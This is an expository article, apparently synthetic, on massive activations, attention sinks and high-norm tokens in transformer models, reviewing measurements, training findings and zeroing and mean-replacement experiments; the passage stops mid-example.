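# Massive activations, attention sinks and high-norm register tokens in transformers

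## How transformers compute, and the three phenomena in question

A transformer is a neural network that represents a sequence of items as vectors and updates those vectors over many layers. Most large language models are transformers, and so are many image models. Researchers have found three unusual phenomena in trained transformers. Massive activations are single numbers thousands of times larger than their neighbors, attention sinks are tokens that receive a lot of attention despite having little meaning, and high-norm tokens are image patches whose vectors are far longer than the rest. The three often occur together, and they make it harder to store models at low numerical precision and to interpret their internal states. Researchers still disagree about what they do. They may be constants that an analyst can subtract and then ignore, or they may be working parts whose behavior depends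 on the input.

### Tokens, channels and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and treats each patch as a token. The entries of a token's vector are its channels (also called dimensions or features). An activation is the value of one channel, at one token, at one depth in the network.

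Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the token's vector. This vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream, is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. A block's output stays in the sum until a later block adds its negative, so one early block can set a value that lasts through most of the network.

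In most current language models a block reads a normalized copy of the stream, an arrangement known as pre-norm. For a token vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ entering block $i$:

$$\mathbf{h}_{i+1} = \mathbf{h}_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}_i))$$

RMSNorm comes from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each channel $j$ by a learned gain $g_j$:

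$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h})_j = \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}}\; g_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of channels. (The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias.) Before the gain is applied, every normalized vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, so no channel can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, however large it was. Every channel is divided by the same number, so a very large value in one channel shrinks the others. With four channels, (1, 1, 1, 1) passes through unchanged, while (1000, 1, 1, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002), which leaves almost nothing of the other three channels in the block's input.

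The feed-forward block works on each token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the version in the Llama family of models as

$$F(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{gate}}\mathbf{h}) \odot (\mathbf{W}_{\text{up}}\mathbf{h})\big)$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the normalized vector, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones to about zero. The entries inside the outer brackets are the block's neurons. Since each neuron multiplies two readings of the same input, its output can grow with the square of that input.

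### Attention

Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. An attention block holds many heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head multiplies the normalized vector by three learned matrices to get a query $\mathbf{q}$, a key $\mathbf{k}$ and a value $\mathbf{v}$. The weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$, and the head's output at $t$, are

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{l \le t}\exp(\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_l/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}, \qquad \mathbf{o}_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

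with $d_{\text{head}}$ the length of the query and key vectors. The left-hand formula is a softmax. Its weights are all positive and sum to one, so a head cannot give zero weight to everything. It can still produce almost nothing, if most of the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

The sums stop at $t$ because text-generating models are causal, which means a token draws only on itself and on earlier tokens. The first token can draw only on itself, and every later token can draw on the first. Vision transformers and some older language models lack this restriction.

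Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it moves. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine the content it moves. This matters below because a head can move the same vector in amounts that vary from token to token.

### The three phenomena, with an example of each

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a loose definition: an activation is massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median of its hidden state (the full set of activations at one depth). In LLaMA2-7B, the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." produces massive activations only on "Summer" and the first period. In this model they always occur in channels 1415 and 2533, and the largest is around 2,600, where the median is 0.2. Sun, Canziani and colleagues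 call the tokens and channels where massive activations occur spike tokens and spike channels.

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many later tokens, regardless of its meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They averaged attention in Llama-2-7B over 256 short sentences and found that heads throughout the layers above the bottom two attended heavily to the first token, whichever word it was. A sink head puts most of its attention on such a token for most inputs. A model's sink ratio is the share of its heads whose attention to the first token exceeds a set threshold.

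Thresholds differ between papers and are not interchangeable. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds up all the attention a token receives and compares the total with the average over tokens, citing a cutoff of 1,000 times that average. Because each token's attention weights sum to one, the average is exactly 1, and a sequence shorter than 1,000 tokens cannot contain a sink by this measure, even if every head puts all its attention on the first token. Su and colleagues also hold that a sink must contribute little information relative to the attention it receives.

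High-norm tokens occur in vision transformers. The norm of a vector is its length. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. They found that most patch vectors at the output had norms below 100, while 2.37% exceeded 150, a cutoff they picked by hand. The high-norm patches typically show uniform background and look almost the same as the patches around them. When the researchers trained models with registers, their name for a few extra input tokens that carry no image content, the patches no longer had extreme norms.

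A token's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared channel values, so one massive activation is enough to make the token high-norm. But a high-norm token doesn't necessarily contain a massive activation, because many moderately large channel values can add up to the same norm.

### First sightings

The earliest observations concern BERT, a 2018 language model that reads a whole passage at once and marks the end of each text with a separator token. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) measured attention in BERT's 144 heads on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separators. If attention had been spread evenly, the two separators in a passage would together have received about 1/64 of it.

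Clark and colleagues concluded that attention to the separator works as a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function does not apply. For example, one head linked direct objects to their verbs, and on words that were not nouns it mostly attended to the separator. They also found that from layer 5 on, the gradient of BERT's loss with respect to attention to the separator was very small. A gradient measures the effect of small changes, so this result does not show what happens if the separator is removed. Another explanation was that separators collect a summary of the text for other heads to use. Heads would then attend broadly to the text when processing a separator, but more than 90% of the attention from separators went to separators. The review *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports that special tokens look less important when attention is weighted by the length of the vectors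 it moves.

Separately, *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found extreme values in a handful of "outlier dimensions" in BERT-like models, channels where the LayerNorm's learned scaling factor and bias are both abnormally large. Zeroing 48 such parameters in RoBERTa, a BERT variant, raised its loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while zeroing 48 random ones raised it to 2.00. Disabling BERT's two outliers after fine-tuning the model on a language task lowered scores by up to 44 points, but disabling them before fine-tuning never lowered scores by more than 3. A trained network can therefore depend on a component and still learn to do without it if training continues after the component is removed. This is one reason to treat intervention and retraining as separate kinds of evidence.

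In 2023, Xiao and colleagues wanted language models to run on endless text while storing keys and values only for recent tokens, but the models failed as soon as the first tokens were dropped. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 5,158 without the first tokens and 5.40 with the first four kept. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered far more than their meaning. Darcet and colleagues described high-norm patches the same year. In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues showed that attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations, and argued that registers in vision models do the same job.

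### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons and channels are often hard to interpret because they respond in unrelated contexts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to rewrite a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. In the standard form, given for instance in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder turns the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a vector $\mathbf{f}$ and a decoder rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ from it:

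$$f_i = \sigma(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

Each entry $f_i$ of $\mathbf{f}$ is a latent. The encoder computes it from a learned direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ and a learned bias $b_i$, and the decoder multiplies it by $\mathbf{u}_i$, the latent's direction in the dictionary. The function $\sigma$, for example ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. There are usually many more latents than channels. Training minimizes a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023):

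$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

Ideally, training would penalize the number of active latents, but a count has no useful gradient. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes the sum of their sizes, $\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$, as a differentiable stand-in. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Some later designs penalize the count directly. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses a function called JumpReLU that zeroes each latent below its own learned threshold and leaves it unchanged above. Researchers usually judge an SAE by the mean number of active latents and by how much the language model's loss changes when $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ replaces $\mathbf{x}$.

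Two features of these formulas matter for extreme values. First, the decoder bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ adds the same vector at every token, so it can represent a constant that is present everywhere, but a constant that appears only on the first token needs its own latent. Second, the error is squared, so missing a value of 2,600 by 1% adds 676 to the total, while missing an ordinary value of 0.2 completely adds only 0.04.

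### Constant, variable amount or variable content

"It is just a bias" can mean several things, and three possibilities need separating.

A component may have the same value for every input. An analyst could then write the number down once and subtract it.

Or the component may be a fixed vector that the model delivers in an amount that depends on the input. Attention sinks make this a live option. Write $s$ for the sink token and split a head's output into the sink's part and the rest:

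$$\mathbf{o}_t = A_{t,s}\,\mathbf{v}_s + (1 - A_{t,s})\sum_{j \ne s}\tilde{A}_{t,j}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

where $\tilde{A}_{t,j}$ are the weights on the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, drop the sink's own term because its value vector is close to zero in the models they measured. What remains is a dial. With 90% of the attention on the sink, the head passes on its other content at a tenth of full strength, and with 50%, at half. The vector $\mathbf{v}_s$ can be perfectly constant while $A_{t,s}$ changes from token to token. Sinks do not all have small value vectors, however. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a large one can dominate a head's output at many positions, and then the attention weight also sets how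 much of a fixed vector the head adds.

*Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) argues that spikes form one rigid vector, that the key and query matrices use it to attract attention, and that the value matrix maps it to almost nothing. Even if the paper is right about the vector, the amount of attention the vector attracts may carry information.

The remaining possibility is a computation that puts different information in the same place for different inputs. Darcet and colleagues interpret high-norm tokens this way, as storage for information about the whole image. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible example in a language model. A pair of latents in Gemma 2 2B seemed to separate casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

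Setting a component to zero cannot tell these apart, since removing a needed constant does as much harm as removing needed information. The more useful test is mean replacement, which sets a value to its average over many inputs and so removes only its variation. It has to come in steps. First fix the vector to its mean and let the attention weights vary freely, then fix the weights as well. If the model needs the component at all, the predictions are:

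| Intervention | Same value for every input | Fixed vector, variable amount | Variable content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Fix the vector to its mean, leave the amount free | No harm | No harm | Harm |
| Fix both the vector and the amount | No harm | Harm | Harm |

Sun, Chen and colleagues set massive activations to their means and saw almost no change in performance, which is strong evidence that the spike values are constant. But their intervention still let later attention weights vary, so it belongs in the middle row and cannot distinguish the first column from the second.

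Retraining is another way to separate those two. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with an added gate that scales each head's output. The sink ratio was 46.0% in the standard model, 41.3% with a gate that had one learned setting per head, and 6.4% with a gate computed from the current token's vector. If sinks only supplied a constant, one might have expected the fixed gate to replace them. The inference is indirect, because a new model that works without sinks shows what can replace them but not what they carry in a model that has them.

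Two natural tests apply to content that varies between inputs. One is to replace a token's vector with the one from a different input and check whether the output changes to match that input. The other is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information out of the vector. A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

### Two senses of "always on"

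Massive activations and some SAE latents are both described as "always on", but in different senses. A massive activation appears in nearly every prompt, but on very few tokens. The exact share depends on prompt length. Two spike tokens are 0.05% of a 4,096-token text, but a quarter of the eight-token sentence about summer and winter. A dense latent is active on a large share of tokens, which Sun, Stolfo and colleagues define as more than 10%.

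Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values in BERT's outlier dimensions on up to 95% of tokens, so these dimensions are at best related to massive activations. Newer models can have both kinds of outlier, in different channels. Earlier work on compressing models required outlier features to have large values on at least 6% of tokens. Using that definition, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which was a spike channel.

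Attention sinks connect the two senses. The sink is a single token, but a sink head adds $A_{t,s}\,\mathbf{v}_s$ at every later position $t$. Unless $\mathbf{v}_s$ is negligible, a spike that is rare across tokens therefore produces a signal that is dense across them. The training data of an SAE trained on the later positions will contain that signal but not the spike.

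## Where massive activations and attention sinks appear in language models

The simplest way to study extreme values is to run a trained model on ordinary text and record its activations and attention weights without changing anything. These measurements show how large the values are, where they occur and how much they vary between inputs.

### Sizes and channels

Sun, Chen and colleagues listed the largest activations in one hidden state of three models:

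| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 157 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 50.5 | 47 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 303 | 0.3 |

Activation sizes drop abruptly after the few massive ones. LLaMA2-13B has two massive activations, and no other activation exceeds 51. LLaMA2-7B has four, because two tokens each carry a large value in the same two channels. The channels with massive activations differ between models (2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B, 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral) but stay the same across inputs.

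Across 100 texts, the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141.0. The second largest in magnitude had a mean of −1,507.0 and a standard deviation of 83.0. Both standard deviations are 5.5% of the mean's magnitude, and in LLaMA2-13B they are about 1%, whereas ordinary activations have standard deviations larger than their means.

In absolute terms, though, 141 is still about 700 times the median activation, so subtracting the mean from the raw vector would often leave a remainder far larger than most of the other entries. Normalization probably removes much of that remainder. The two spikes have the same relative spread, as they would if they grew and shrank together, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that spike channels keep nearly fixed ratios to one another. RMSNorm divides out a common change of scale, so the input to later blocks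 should vary less than the raw activations do.

In the two LLaMA2 models, none of the channels with massive activations is also an outlier feature, the other kind of extreme value known from work on model compression. A channel is an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, on more than 90 of the 100 texts. A channel with a magnitude of 8 everywhere would therefore qualify, even though 8 is far too small to count as a massive activation.

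### Which tokens

Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models into three classes by which tokens carry massive activations. In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token carries them. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period or line break does too. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, massive activations also appear on other punctuation and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

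Sun, Canziani and colleagues then tested whether it matters which token comes first. In seven Llama and Qwen models, they put every vocabulary entry in first position and counted how many became spike tokens. The share ranged from 98.40% in two Qwen2.5 models to 99.93% in two Qwen3 models. In Llama 2 7B it was 31,887 of 32,000. The same entries rarely spiked at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had stayed close to their starting values.

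In these models, being first is almost always enough to give a token massive activations, but this isn't true of every model. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) examined 18 models with and without the start token that many developers put in front of every text. On the sentence "Summer is warm. Winter is cold", Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had massive activations with the start token but none when "Summer" came first. Gemma 3 models had them with or without the start token, though they were smaller without it, and OLMo-2-7B had none in either case.

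The survey also weakens the link between massive activations and tokens with little meaning. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, massive activations also occurred on words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold". *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports them on every token in Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, but it uses a looser measure. It adds up each token's three largest activations and does not require any of them to be 1,000 times the median. Outlier features would therefore also count, and the result may partly reflect them.

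### Which layers

In most models, massive activations appear suddenly, stay almost constant through the middle layers and vanish near the end. Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified the blocks responsible. They number attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so the table converts their block numbers to layer numbers.

| Model | Number of layers | Layers that create the spike | Layers that cancel it |
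|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39, 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

Between these layers, each block's addition to the spike channels is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the existing spike. The residual stream therefore carries the spike forward largely unchanged until a late block cancels it.

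Massive activations develop differently in some models. Owen and colleagues found that the values keep rising with depth in Gemma-2-2B and several Gemma 3 models, which normalize each block's output as well as its input. In Falcon-2-11B, the values rise in several steps.

### Newer open models

*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, by Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), is the widest survey of recent models. They ran 24 models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts (about 19.5 million tokens) and recorded the largest activation in each model. They also applied the two-part criterion of Sun, Chen and colleagues, but compared each value with the median of its own token's vector rather than the median of the whole hidden state.

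By their count, 20 of the 24 models pass. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B are doubtful passes because their listed peaks are only about 59 and 742 times the median of their token, so they pass only if some other token in the layer qualifies. Of the four models that fail, Qwen2.5-1.5B reaches 7,968, but the rest of that token's vector is large too, so the ratio is only 574. The other three, all Qwen3.5 models, fail because their activations are small overall.

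The peaks range from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B. Owen and colleagues had to run the Gemma 3 models at higher precision because float16, a common 16-bit format, cannot represent values above 65,536.

Larger models within a family usually have larger peaks, but peaks differ much more between families. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, had far lower peaks than ordinary models of similar size. For example, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 1,512, compared with 35,328 for Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues compared only two such pairs, and the models in a pair may differ in other ways, so the design may not be the cause. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, barely changed the middle-layer peaks of three Qwen2.5 models.

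### Measuring attention sinks

Attention sinks need a measure of their own, and the usual one comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head $h$ in layer $l$, they average the attention that token $k$ receives from itself and from all later tokens. They then count the heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{i,k}^{l,h}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\big[\alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon\big]$$

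Here $T$ is the length of the text, $L$ the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads per layer, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The sink ratio is this quantity for the first token ($k=1$).

Gu and colleagues use $\epsilon = 0.3$ and texts of 64 tokens. They concede that there is no principled way to choose the best threshold. The length has to stay fixed because the sink ratio tends to fall as texts get longer. If every token spread its attention evenly, the first token's average would be about 0.074, so a head counts toward the ratio once the first token gets roughly four times that. A head that gives the first token 31% of its attention counts as much as one that gives it 99%, so a sink ratio of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of all attention goes to the sink.

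They measured the ratio on natural text, on random tokens and on a single token repeated 64 times:

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Most sinks remain when the input is random tokens, so they do not depend on the text making sense. They disappear completely in three of the models when the input is a single token repeated. Mistral and LLaMA represent position only through the distance between tokens, inside the attention step. Gu and colleagues prove that in such models, if all the tokens are the same, each one averages identical value vectors and ends up with the same hidden state as the first. Every token then has massive activations, and the attention spreads over all of them. GPT-2 adds a separate position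 vector to each token's embedding, which keeps its first token distinct.

Sinks do not require a large model either. Gu and colleagues found them even in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters.

### When they appear during training

Gu and colleagues also trained small LLaMA-style models, with about 60 million parameters apart from the embeddings, for 20,000 steps. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then became stronger, reaching 18.2% of heads. When they cut the training text from 5 billion tokens to as little as 50 million but kept the number of steps fixed, the sinks disappeared. The models trained on less data also overfitted, but a further check indicated that overfitting was not why the sinks disappeared.

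Longer training seems to strengthen sinks, but its effect on the size of the spikes is less consistent. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and another on 200 billion. The model trained on more tokens had a higher sink ratio (63.3% versus 46.0%) but a smaller maximum spike (1,848 versus 3,818). Chen and colleagues examined intermediate versions of Ling-mini, released by its developers, and saw the maximum spike grow from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. The models and training recipes differ, but together these results suggest that a stronger sink does not need a larger spike.

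### Models that use full attention only in some layers

Standard attention, also called full attention, compares every pair of tokens, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the text length. Linear attention instead updates a fixed-size summary with each token, which takes less computation but makes exact recall harder. Several recent models are hybrids that use full attention in some layers and a less computationally demanding method in the rest. These models are useful for testing whether massive activations serve a purpose in full attention. If so, the activations should appear just before the full-attention layers that use them.

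In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models that mix linear and full attention. They first tested 24-layer models with two full-attention layers each, covering five kinds of linear attention and two model sizes. For each text, they picked the token that received the most attention from later tokens and tracked its largest activation from layer to layer. In 99.4% to 100% of cases, this activation was higher in the layer just before full attention than in any other layer of the preceding linear-attention stretch.

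A layer picked at random would match 9.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because non-sink tokens also peaked there in 41% to 94% of cases. The height of the peak better separates sinks from other tokens. On average, the sink token's peak was 1.9 to 28 times the largest earlier value in the same stretch of layers, compared with at most about 1.5 times for other tokens.

In one model, layer 11 wrote an extreme value into a single channel of a token, the token served as a sink in the full attention of layer 12, and layer 12 then added an opposite value that removed most of the extreme one. In an ordinary transformer, these steps are spread over nearly the whole depth of the model.

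Models with more full-attention layers fall in between. In the larger models that use Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention, the activation between two peaks averaged 18% of the lower peak when one layer in twelve used full attention, 27% with one in six, and 78% with one in three. Su, Sun and colleagues also trained models with a single full-attention layer at different depths, and the peak moved with that layer. This is better evidence than the correlation alone that full attention determines where the peak forms.

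The pattern recurs in 12 public models from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters. In eleven of them, the peak preceded full attention in at least 90% of cases. The exception was Nemotron-H-8B, at exactly 75%, which is consistent with the peak preceding three of its four attention layers on every text. Between peaks, the sink token's largest activation averaged 245 to 413 in Nemotron-H but only 14 to 24 in Qwen3.5. The Qwen3.5 values are too small to count as massive by the usual definition, but they are still four to twelve times those of the other tokens the researchers checked.

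### Why a small spread does not reveal a function

A value that hardly varies may be a bias the model needs or a leftover with no effect on the output. Means and standard deviations alone cannot distinguish the two.

The first token of a causal model can draw only on itself, so if every text begins with the same start token, that token's vector is identical in every text. In Zamba2-1.2B, for example, the sink token's average height between peaks was 98.20 with a zero-width confidence interval, as one would expect from a fixed start token. The spread that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured is more informative because they left out the start token by default, as Owen and colleagues point out. The first word could therefore differ from text to text, but the largest values still varied by only a few percent.

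The sink ratio also cannot show whether later tokens receive a constant vector in varying amounts, because it averages over positions and then applies a cutoff. An activation's size doesn't indicate how important it is to the model either. LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-2-11B both meet the criterion for massive activations, but Owen and colleagues found that setting these activations to zero ruins LLaMA-2-7B and only slightly harms Falcon-2-11B.

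## Removing or fixing the extreme values in trained language models

Intervention experiments change a value inside a trained model while it runs, then measure how much worse its predictions become. If a massive activation has no effect on the output, removing it should not make the predictions worse.

### Setting massive activations to zero or to their means

Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B at the layer where these values first appear, then ran the remaining layers as usual. The edit changed up to four numbers in LLaMA2-7B and two in LLaMA2-13B. They measured perplexity on three text collections and average zero-shot accuracy (without worked examples) on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

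| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
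| LLaMA2-13B | Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Setting the extreme values to zero destroys both models' performance. Three of the benchmarks offer two answers per question and the other two usually offer four, so random guessing would average about 40%.

As a control, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of roughly median size, and performance did not drop. This shows that editing a few activations does not always break the model. The control is still weak, because zeroing a value of 2,600 is a change about 10,000 times larger than zeroing one of 0.2.

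Zeroing a spike also enlarges the token's other channels after normalization. In the earlier RMSNorm example, replacing the 1000 in (1000, 1, 1, 1) with zero raises the other three normalized channels from about 0.002 to about 1.15, nearly 600 times. The token's ordinary content, which the spike had suppressed, then reaches every later block, and the token's key and value vectors change completely. The collapse therefore shows that the model depends on the spike, but not which of the spike's effects it depends on.

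Mean replacement avoids this problem because it keeps the spike and removes only its variation. Sun, Chen and colleagues computed the means on 100 texts from RedPajama, a public training corpus, and tested on other texts. Perplexity rose by at most 0.02. The two models therefore don't need the variation in these few values, at least for predicting ordinary text and answering these benchmarks.

### Models that tolerate zeroing

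The collapse does not happen in every model. Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 17 models in their survey that have massive activations when the text begins with a start token. The table gives perplexity on WikiText before and after zeroing.

| Effect of zeroing | Models |
|---|---|
| Little or none | GPT-2 (30.42 to 30.57), Phi-2 (64.40 to 64.30), OPT-6.7B (10.99 to 10.99), Falcon-2-11B (4.91 to 5.28), Gemma-2-9B (6.38 to 7.09), Gemma-3-1B (9.79 to 10.21), Gemma-3-12B (5.49 to 5.52), Phi-4 (6.08 to 6.23) |
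| Serious | Falcon-7B (10.89 to 110), Gemma-2-2B (8.05 to 102), Gemma-3-4B (6.88 to 172) |
| Ruinous | LLaMA-2-7B (5.13 to 8,977), LLaMA-3.2-1B (9.07 to 6,249), LLaMA-3.2-3B (7.26 to 18,441), OLMo-7B (7.14 to 15,550), Mistral-7B (4.99 to 26 million), Gemma-7B (6.40 to about $10^{24}$) |

Neither a model's size nor its family predicts how much zeroing its massive activations will harm it. Zeroing them barely affects Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B but severely degrades Gemma-3-4B, which lies between them in size. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would be harmed, only a weak tendency for the harm to be greater where the massive activations appear abruptly, stay level and vanish abruptly.

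That tendency suggests that in some of the harmless cases, later layers may write the values again after the edit. The researchers zeroed the values only at the layer where they first appear, but in Phi-2 and OPT the activations build up gradually over many layers, and in Falcon-2-11B they rise in several steps. If later layers do restore the values, the models that tolerate zeroing may still depend on their massive activations. Zeroing the same channels after every layer would test this.

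Replacing the extreme values with their means was harmless in all 17 models, and perplexity on WikiText changed by at most 0.02. Much of this result was guaranteed, because a fixed start token has the same spike in every text, so replacing that spike with its mean changes nothing. The result is informative only for spikes on later tokens, for which Owen and colleagues computed a separate mean. The LLaMA2 experiments of Sun, Chen and colleagues are the better test, because their texts did not begin with a start token.

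### Dropping the first tokens from memory

Another intervention removes whole tokens from the model's cache instead of changing their activations. In the experiments on endless text described earlier, Xiao and colleagues kept only the keys and values of recent tokens. Llama-2-13B's performance collapsed once the first tokens were gone, and keeping four of them, or putting four line breaks in their place, restored it.

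They also varied how many of the first tokens stay in the cache, using 400,000 tokens of books:

| Model | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

Falcon and Pythia get worse without their first tokens but do not collapse. Restoring one of these tokens is enough to repair three of the models, while Llama-2-7B needs about four. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 learned to use several sinks because its training texts did not begin with a consistent token. But they say the other models' training texts didn't either, so this does not explain why Llama-2-7B needs more tokens.

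Their explanation for the collapse is more convincing. The first token usually contributes the largest term to the denominator of the softmax, so removing it makes the weights on the other tokens grow until they sum to one. In a head that had 95% of its attention on the first token, those weights grow twentyfold, and the head adds twenty times as much content from the other tokens. The success of the line breaks fits this explanation, since any token that attracts the attention could replace the first one.

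But dropping a token removes both its key and its value. The model loses a place to put unneeded attention and the vector that token supplied, so the experiment cannot show which loss causes the damage.

### A fixed vector in a variable amount

These two losses correspond to the two parts of a head's output in the split given earlier, the sink's part and the rest. With $\mathbf{r}_t$ for the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, the split is

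$$\mathbf{o}_t = A_{t,s}\,\mathbf{v}_s + (1 - A_{t,s})\,\mathbf{r}_t$$

Sun, Chen and colleagues use the same split, but put all the tokens where attention concentrates into the first term.

Suppose the sink's value vector is always (2, 0) and the average of the others is (0, 10). One query gives the sink a weight of 0.95, and another gives it 0.40.

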